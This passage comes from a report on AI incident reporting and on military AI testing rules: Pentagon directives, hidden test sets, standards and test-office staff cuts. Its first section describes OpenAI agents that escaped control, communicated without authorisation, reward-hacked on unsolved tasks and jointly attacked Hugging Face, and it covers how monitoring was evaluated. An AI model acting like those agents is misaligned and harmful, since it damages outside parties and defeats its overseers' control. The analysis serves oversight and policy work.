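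| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face went public and told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward a day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its team had seen the first signs. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not recognize the significance of those signs. An early warning also did not reach the people who needed it at Minab.

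Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller cases of agents escaping control, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. There is much more public evidence about the Hugging Face attack, partly because OpenAI let outsiders investigate.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later extended the visit to six. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

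Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

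The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model made errors and often accepted the agents' own accounts uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they could trace well over 95% of a sample of the agents' messages to transcripts in their possession. This is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it.

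The largest limitation was the scope. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mostly about a single week. The agreed scope excluded the earlier unauthorised communication during training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation arguably missed the most important parts. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent.

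The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. These questions matter most for preventing another attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover them and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

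### Should developers have to report?

The year before the attack, Ortega proposed compulsory reporting for the most powerful AI systems. He classes their development as "security-critical", along with aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, because the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months.

Under the proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system, an assurance case that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards prevent such help, then finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity company. That would be an incident even if no employee fell for the emails.

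The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate the response, examine the model and its logs, and order every relevant developer to make changes.

Staff can quickly check an event against this definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which is harder to judge without an expert. The new definition also covers near misses, as nuclear reporting does. In 2024 a US nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

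However, the proposal gives developers a reason to make few claims, since each claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But staff would then have to decide what counts as unacceptable, which brings back much of the vagueness the proposal was meant to avoid.

The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the proposal as written would probably have missed most of the attack.

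### Objections to compulsory reporting

Developers may object that reporting takes time away from fixing the problem. Ortega answers that the duty would apply only to the most advanced systems and the most serious threats, and that most events would not weaken any claim. This is a good answer for small firms, but the burden on a large developer would depend on how many claims the agency demanded.

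Liability is a harder problem, because a company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. Ortega does not address this. Aviation regulators handle it by waiving penalties for honest mistakes, which suits a near miss with no victim. A waiver would be less fair if it also prevented an outside company like Hugging Face from seeking compensation.

Secrecy affects both companies and armed forces. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told The Indian Express that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their intellectual property. That is a reasonable answer to a company worried about its intellectual property, but an armed force has to worry about helping an enemy. It could share the general cause of a failure and keep the details classified. If a system for detecting trucks failed, for example,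 it would be fairly safe to reveal after a repair that testers had not tried it in winter, but revealing that it misses trucks with snow on the roof would show an enemy how to hide them.

### What the law requires so far

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

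The 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

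Congress has considered bills that would require incident reporting nationally, but Tam's *United States* notes that none has become law. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The attack also exposed gaps in the state laws. GovAI reports that, according to California officials, the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after tracing it to its own agents. Most of the delay came before OpenAI traced the attack, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed or understood.

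The size threshold leaves out many systems. Matias and Zhang point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm. Many military image detectors, including the Missouri missile-site classifier, are also far too small to qualify, so these laws would not require anyone to report their failures.

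### From explanation to prediction

Investigators can usually find warning signs after a failure, but those signs would not necessarily have predicted it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and ten end in a serious breach. One warning sign appears in nine of those ten, and in 99 of the 990 tests that end safely. Investigators who study only the breaches will find the sign in 90% of them. But of the 108 tests with the sign, only nine, or about 8%, end in a breach.

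The sign is still useful, because the risk without it is only about 0.1%. But nobody could calculate either figure from a database that contains only failures. Developers and armed forces would also need records of tests and missions that went well.

OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack has a similar weakness. The company used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring software, then searched earlier training records and found that similar behaviour had been increasing. This helps explain the attack, but it is somewhat like testing an image classifier on the pictures it was trained on. A fairer test would run the monitor on new models and count both the problems it catches and its false alarms.

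The review does suggest one promising predictor, which is whether any model has ever solved the task. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Developers could check this predictor on an isolated network by giving some agents impossible tasks and others difficult but solvable ones, then comparing how often each group breaks the rules. If the agents with impossible tasks broke the rules more often, and the same happened with other models and tests, developers would know which tests to watch most closely.

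Researchers had known for years that agents sometimes cheat on tests, a kind of failure called reward hacking. That knowledge was not enough to predict that hundreds of agents would work together to attack an outside company. The attack surprised one of the outside investigators, who wrote about it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Records predict best when conditions stay the same. The United crew's narrow escape was a good warning for TWA because both airlines flew the same approach over the same mountain. An AI developer may replace its model within weeks, which can make a report about the old one much less useful. Some causes of failure may outlast the model, such as impossible tasks, rushed reviewers or outdated target records.

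Hoffmann's study explains past harm and does not test any forecasts. Researchers could test the database's predictive value by giving one group of experts all the entries up to a certain date and asking a similar group to work without them. Both groups would forecast which kinds of system will fail over the following year, and how. To be useful, the first group's forecasts would have to be more accurate than both the second group's and a simple assumption that the year's failures will resemble those of the year before. Since the database depends so heavily on the press, the researchers should score the forecasts against failures found by systematic checks of a fixed set of systems. Otherwise, the experts might only be predicting what journalists will write about.

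## What do rules and standards require before an AI system is fielded?

The documents that set out what evidence an armed force needs before fielding an AI system differ in how binding they are. Legislation and treaties are binding law, which officials cannot set aside on their own authority. Directives, instructions and manuals are internal orders that bind people inside a ministry, but the ministry can change them or grant exceptions. Guidance is only advisory, and technical standards are voluntary until a contract or a regulator requires them.

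In the United States, this distinction has mattered in practice since January 2026, when the Pentagon's AI strategy created a board that can waive "non-statutory" requirements. In principle, the board can waive nearly every requirement described here that Congress has not written into law.

### What the law itself demands

Congress has written little law about testing AI. Its main safeguard is an older rule in Title 10 of the US Code, which requires a major weapons programme of any kind to complete operational testing before it moves beyond a small first production run. Whether a programme counts as major depends largely on its cost, so the rule would probably cover an expensive new combat drone but not a chatbot subscription.

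The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. Neither provision sets a minimum level of performance for a system.

Two later proposals would go further. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), introduced on 8 June and sent to the Armed Services Committee, would put design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into law. A section of the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House had not adopted that section. In December 2026, Defense Daily's *Pentagon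 Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in Congress about the Pentagon's own plan for such a command.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members, including Britain and China, to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful, but it does not specify what tests should support that determination. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

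### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order commonly called Directive 3000.09, requires "rigorous" verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. If the software changes after operational testing, testers must repeat earlier checks, known as regression testing, to see whether the change has damaged a safety feature. According to a summary in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the procedures are also meant to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to stop an attack.

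A computer can check a geographic limit and a tester can check a stop button, but whether a weapon "works as intended" is a matter of degree. The directive leaves each programme to decide how often the weapon must work as intended.

The directive also does not cover unarmed platforms, autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It would not apply to the Missouri missile-site classifier or, it seems, to a decision aid such as the Maven Smart System, even though a wrong record in Maven can lead to a strike.

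Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Officials can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That statement is now old, and DefenseScoop says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is in practice.

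A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Department of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text in August, and no replacement appears to have come out since.

### The test set that developers never see

The Department of Defense's operational test manual of December 2024, numbered 5000.101, is an internal order too, but it is far more specific about evidence. The Department of Defense divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

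| Dataset | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Setting the model's weights; nobody may use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring the trained model, so that both sides evaluate it in the same way |
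| Independent test | Testers only | Judging operational performance on examples that appear in none of the other sets |

("Validation" here is a machine-learning term for tuning and has nothing to do with checking that a system meets its users' needs.)

The independent set is the most valuable of the four because developers can fit a model to any test they can repeat. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which is right 80% of the time, and scores them all on the same 100 pictures. By luck alone, the best version will score about 87%. The company could submit that version and truthfully report its score, but the detector would still be right only 80% of the time, as a test on new pictures would show. Cannaday and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they tried more than 200 combinations of detectors on the same 16 missile sites.

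According to the manual, the independent set should draw on existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use, and represent real operations. It should allow for false or erroneous inputs and mix familiar examples with ones unlike the training data. For the missile-site classifier, testers might add sites in snow, sites wider than its 250-metre window and empty launch pads. Pictures may be real or synthetic. The manual also lets testers expand the set over time, which would help them keep up with changes in an enemy's equipment and habits.

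Two gaps remain. The manual forbids any "common instance" between the independent set and the others, but neighbouring frames of drone video count as different instances. Testers who follow the wording but not its purpose could therefore still reward a model for memorising. The hidden pictures can also become less secret over time. If testers report a score on them after every update, developers learn a little about them each time, and after enough updates the hidden set works much like an ordinary test set. Adding new pictures helps, provided testers report the scores on them separately.

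Test plans must also say how testers will evaluate the model with the system's other components and its operators, which changes after fielding will trigger new tests, and how someone will notice drift in the incoming data. Separate survivability tests must include attacks such as data poisoning. The test organisations must also support safeguards such as a way to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly.

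### What the manual leaves out

This applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Developers of air-combat agents commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Generative AI includes the language models behind chatbots and AI agents. According to the manual, an update will follow once test procedures for these systems mature.

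That admission is reasonable because the four datasets fit these systems poorly. An agent that learns in a simulator may have no fixed set of training pictures, and a language model's developer may be unable to show that a question was absent from billions of web pages. The excluded systems still need testing, because the Pentagon's general rules on operational testing and on software apply to them, but those rules do not cover how to build a hidden test for a model that writes free text. The manual also requires test plans to account for hallucinations, even though these are mostly a problem of the generative models it excludes.

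The gap has mattered more since 2024 because the manual doesn't cover the systems the Pentagon now most wants to field quickly. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, another official list, still recorded no change to the manual's original text.

### Guidance that programmes may ignore

The Pentagon's two guidebooks on developmental testing have less force. The one on autonomous systems states that it "is not a directive". It recommends assurance cases, continuous testing and task-by-task certification, but a programme that skips these methods breaks no rule. It also warns that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems dates from February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

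A 2021 Defense Department memorandum on responsible AI falls between advice and an order. It sets out six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the subject by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published in October 2026. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she described the text as a memo and "not a department instruction", but said the department had signalled that people should follow it.

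The watchdog surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is hard to add late because engineers have to build the logging into the system. The operational test manual requires a monitoring plan for the programmes it covers, so the three projects probably either fell outside the manual or had not yet been reached by its requirement.

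### Orders to field faster

The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) is an internal order that emphasizes speed. It launches seven priority projects, including Swarm Forge, a competition to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with and against AI. It also sets a target of deploying new frontier models within 30 days of their public release.

The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding a new model leaves enough time for some useful tests. For example, detecting a doubling of serious errors from 2% to 4% requires marking 1,140 answers from the old model and 1,140 from the new one, which would take one expert about 38 hours at a minute per answer. But 30 days is too short for most tests of the whole organisation, such as an exercise in which staff work at wartime speed with planted errors. If the Pentagon keeps to the target, it will often have to field a model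 on evidence about the model alone, unless it can add the new version to exercises already scheduled.

The waiver board is harder to judge. Some requirements should be waived, such as a second security review that repeats the first. But the requirement for a hidden test set appears only in a manual, so the board could in principle waive that too. A waiver would be less worrying if the board had to record which evidence it was giving up and who would bear the risk.

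President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national-security work. It requires them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopt the most advanced commercial models without delay. It also requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The memorandum rescinds its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had set minimum practices for high-impact uses, including realistic testing.

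NSPM-11 orders several things that could fill the gaps:

- **Test methods.** The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials would review them before any publication, and parts may be classified.
- **A test range.** A plan for computing resources should include a range for national-security AI, if Congress pays for it.
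- **Control over changes.** Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The last of these may help testers the most. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it overnight, and earlier test results then apply to a system no longer in use. If agencies enforce the clause, they will at least know when to retest. The clause will not help when an agent's stored memory changes its behaviour but the model stays the same.

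Later orders show the department accepting less evidence in order to field systems sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on systems that defend against drones. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals. They must also use test results from other services that face the same threat, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids needless repetition, but a detector that worked at a desert base may fail at an Arctic one against the same drone. The service could repeat the review there only if approvers counted the new climate as a material change.

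In October the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme for autonomous warfare, wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* adds that the letter gives no date for operational testing. Combat is a realistic test, but it reveals failures only when they happen, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. A competition has the same flaw as choosing among the 20 versions of the detector. The winner's score is partly due to luck, so the system needs a fresh test before anyone relies on that score.

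Some recent orders loosen the rules, but an instruction in force since 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such code needs the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and a person must approve changes to safety-critical functions. The rule also covers AI-written automated tests, which is sensible because a model can make the same mistake about a requirement in both the program and the test.

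### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part, an internal order, covers AI across defence, including decision aids that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It applies from planning and requirements through verification and validation to use. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks. British safety rules also expect a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The American manual is more exact about who may see which data, while the British approach places more emphasis on explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

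NATO fields few weapons of its own, so its texts mostly guide national governments. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use, including reliability, which means that each application should have a well-defined use and be tested for safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard in 2023, and the revised 2024 strategy called for a network of test facilities across the alliance. Common test methods would let one member rely on another's results, but only for the conditions the other member tested.

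Much less is public about China. Regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and Chinese practice divides the work into performance trials, operational trials and assessment in service, which on paper resembles the American sequence. In international talks, China has called for military AI to remain safe, reliable and under human control. It has not published an AI test manual comparable to the American one, so outsiders cannot say whether its testers keep a hidden dataset or how they test language models. The lack of a public manual is poor evidence either way, because China publishes little about how it tests any weapon.

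### What technical standards add

A technical standard can supply details that a directive leaves out. A company must follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, when its contract requires it. Engineers list each hazard, rate how severe its consequences could be and estimate how likely it is. These two ratings determine the level of risk, and the higher the level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk.

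On the standard's example scale, an event is improbable if it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring over the life of an item. The standard notes that such probabilities are very difficult to estimate for software, so it uses the amount of control the software has instead. Software that can cause a death with no one able to intervene gets the most demanding treatment, with analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and thorough safety testing. The standard demands less if a person or an independent safeguard can intervene.

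This approach addresses the right question about an autonomous weapon, but the code analysis it requires is little help with a neural network, because nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading its code. The standard is also less strict about software under human control, on the assumption that the person can catch errors. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that assumption.

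Civil aviation has begun to address the first problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people. Under this guidance, developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, then show that their data cover those conditions and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint standard for certifying such systems. An armed force could borrow these methods for an aircraft that keeps to known routes, but an enemy will try to push a combat aircraft outside the conditions its developers defined.

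General AI standards are broader still. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations document their test sets and measures and show performance in conditions similar to those of use, but it expressly lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it is evidence about the organisation's procedures, but little evidence of whether a particular detector works in fog. ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more useful to testers because it describes how to measure and report classifiers' performance so that results are comparable. If Maven's testers had reported their figures in such a form, readers would know whether "60% accuracy" counted missed objects or false detections.

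### Do they set a pass mark?

Critics often complain that these texts prescribe a process without saying how good a system must be. This is mostly true of the operational test manual. It requires measures such as accuracy, precision and recall but sets no minimum for any of them. It also calls for the independent test set to cover operations "with statistical significance" but gives no sample size or confidence level.

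The manual leaves the required performance to the process that sets each programme's requirements. If two programmes test identical detectors that each find 70% of launchers, and one programme requires 60% while the other requires 90%, the first detector passes and the second fails, even though both programmes may have followed the manual. Anyone looking for a pass mark therefore has to find each programme's own requirements, which are often classified. The Defense Acquisition University records that the Pentagon replaced its joint policy for setting requirements in January 2026.

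A programme breaks the manual's rules, however high its score, if it judges operational performance on its training pictures or gives the hidden test set to the developer. The complaint goes too far if it implies otherwise. Both prohibitions are strict, and an outside reviewer could check compliance without knowing anything about launchers.

The complaint applies better to NSPM-11. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required" and robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, but does not specify the requirements or the level. Apart from legal citations, its only numbers are deadlines and time limits, so officials can use it to check whether an agency is late but not whether the agency's AI is good enough. The standard test methods it ordered might supply some numbers.

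A single pass mark for all military AI would still be a mistake, because an analyst can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a weapon. A more useful rule would make each programme state its own pass mark before testing starts, along with the sample size, confidence level and conditions. A launcher detector, for example, might have to show a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence by finding every launcher in a test of at least 59 independent ones, some of them in snow. The official who decides on fielding could still approve a system that failed its test, but would have to do so openly.

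## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

A pass mark gives little protection if the people who apply it want the system to pass. A company gets paid when its product succeeds, and superiors usually judge the officer managing the purchase on whether the product arrives on time and within budget. Results can favour the system even if neither cheats, because every test leaves room for judgement.

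Suppose a detector must find 85% of vehicles and finds 80 in 100 trials. The programme manager investigates the 20 failures and discards eight for reasons such as a loose cable or a vehicle parked in the wrong place. The score becomes 80 out of 92, or 87%, and the detector passes. All eight reasons may be true, but nobody checked the 80 successes for vehicles parked so close that the test was too easy. A tester with no stake in the result has less reason to make this mistake, and can set the rules for discarding trials before seeing any scores.

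Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to deal with this conflict of interest. In a letter dated 12 August, Senator Warren's office (2026) recalls the scandals behind the decision, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The test office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and so can deliver bad news without going through the service that wants the weapon.

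### Who tests what

In Pentagon programs, contractors and the government share developmental testing, but only the government does operational testing, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Civilian institutes also test some of the commercial models that armed forces buy.

| Body | What it tests | What it can see | What power it has |
|---|---|---|---|
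| Developer | Its own model and product | Everything, including the training data | Decides what to report beyond what the contract demands |
| Programme office | The developer's results, sometimes with testers of its own | Whatever the contract provides | Can refuse a product that does not meet the contract |
| Army, Navy and Air Force test agencies | The system, with troops and on military ranges | The delivered system and the results of their own trials | Run the tests but do not decide whether to buy |
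| Operational test office | Oversees the services' operational and live-fire tests | By law, the Pentagon's test records and data | Approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress, but cannot veto a purchase |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; UK AI Security Institute | Commercial AI models, some before release | What companies agree to share, and any model that anyone can download | Set up without legal power to demand a model or stop its release |

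The service test agencies are independent of the company that builds a system but not of the buyer, since each belongs to the service that asked for the system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has the same problem, because it both helps to run Maven and accredits models for it. The agency probably knows more about satellite imagery than any outsider, but it has a reason to want its programme to succeed.

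The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has a similar double role. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the office's Responsible AI Division, whose task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Until August 2025 the CDAO's head reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The office is now under the official in charge of research and engineering, one level further from the top and inside an organisation whose main job is to develop technology.

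The two civilian institutes are more independent of the buyer. One is part of the US Commerce Department, and the other is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both were founded as "AI safety institutes" in 2023 and renamed in 2025. Companies give them unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a company can limit what the institutes see and when. The institutes don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek models that the American institute tested in 2025.

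These institutes mainly test models, not how military units use them. They could measure how often a model follows instructions hidden in a document, but they would not normally see it used in Maven, with classified data and an officer working through 60 recommendations an hour. Someone inside the armed forces still has to test the model under those conditions.

Britain has no close counterpart to the American operational test office. Its Ministry of Defence appoints senior officers for responsible AI, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their work. Publishing the report helps outsiders, but the officers belong to the ministry whose systems they oversee.

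### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational test office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in his memo he cited redundant functions that no law required and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76%, though only 106 of the 126 were filled. Press accounts often say that the office lost about half its staff, but that figure may include military staff, whom GAO did not count.

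Some posts were later restored, and the tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) show 45 by January 2026. The cyber team was back to nine of its former ten posts, but the land-warfare team, which had fallen from 19 to four, had only five. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which covered emerging technologies, a category that would normally include AI.

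The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two before the cut to nearly four with the current 45 posts. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload, because the posts include administrators and some programmes need far more attention than others. The staff cuts do not explain every removal from the list, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

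Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which a tester needs to judge whether a drone can cope with jamming. The office had also relied on a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to manage its test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months when work under that contract stopped.

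The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, according to Defense News, and more junior employees without supervisory powers took over their roles. Lower-ranking officials will find it harder to tell a general that a favoured programme needs another test.

The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets the services field equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase this oversight. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law requires for conventional programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of the pathway.

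The number of posts and the loss of data access are matters of record, but much of GAO's evidence about the effects comes from the office's own staff, who have reasons to defend their jobs. Defense News notes that GAO did not identify any system that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because a fault that nobody tested for may stay hidden until a battle or an accident.

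The office's unclassified annual reports, which gave outsiders a way to check its work, had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. In their letter, the lawmakers point out that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. They are critics of the reorganisation, but anyone can check whether the reports are online.

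### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's October review covered the Pentagon's responsible-AI work more broadly. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects. Pentagon officials had reported 378 uses of AI in all.

Officials for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would monitor them. If GAO had selected the ten at random, this would suggest that between 7% and 65% of all projects had the same problem, at 95% confidence. GAO did not select the projects at random, so even that wide range is unreliable. The survey also cannot show whether the problem is getting worse.

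Three cases are enough to show that not every project has a monitoring plan its officials know about. These answers are fairly credible, since officials gain nothing by admitting ignorance. Favourable answers need more checking. KJZZ reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. That could mean the six projects were riskier than the other four, or that their teams had looked harder for risks.

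Two of the review's other figures are full counts rather than sample estimates. Military Times reports that only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The second figure is harder to interpret because it counts naming an official the same as building a test tool, so having 45% of the actions incomplete does not mean that 45% of the work remained.

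The council that was supposed to settle problems between parts of the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring, so the agreement may not bring in more staff soon.

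### The case for fielding faster

Testing delays useful systems, and troops who go without them may die. GAO found in 2025 that the expected time for 79 major programmes to deliver a first working version averaged about 12 years, up from ten years in a similar count in 2019. Hegseth said at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would rather risk buying some systems that disappoint than leave forces without what they need in a war.

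Suppose a new system that warns convoys about attack drones would save two lives a month, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 40 people before anyone found it. A six-month test that would catch the fault 75% of the time would save six lives on average (0.2 × 40 × 0.75), but 12 people would die because of the delay. On these numbers, the commander should field the system without the test. A two-month test that would catch the fault 60% of the time would be worth doing, because it would save 4.8 lives on average and four people would die because of the delay.

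In this example, a shorter test is better than both a long test and no test, which supports part of Hegseth's case. But if nobody independent has tested the system, the figure of two lives a month probably comes from the company selling it. The best length of test also depends on the possible harm. If the fault could kill 400 people, the six-month test would save 60 lives on average and easily justify the delay.

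Duplicate testing is the easiest delay to reduce. If a developer and a service agency both run the same detector on the same kind of picture, they may be able to share one trial. GAO describes integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share data and planning so that the final test can be smaller. The testers can still judge the shared data separately. An independent analyst who rescored the developer's trials would have noticed the eight discarded failures, even though a second scoring may look redundant.

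Developers also learn things from use in the field that they can't learn on a test range, as Maven's developers found in Ukraine. This is a reason to field systems early where mistakes do little damage and someone records them, but it is a poor reason to field weapons early, because the people harmed by the first mistakes can't benefit from the lessons. Later buyers need those lessons too, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that federal agencies start collecting them and applying them to later purchases.

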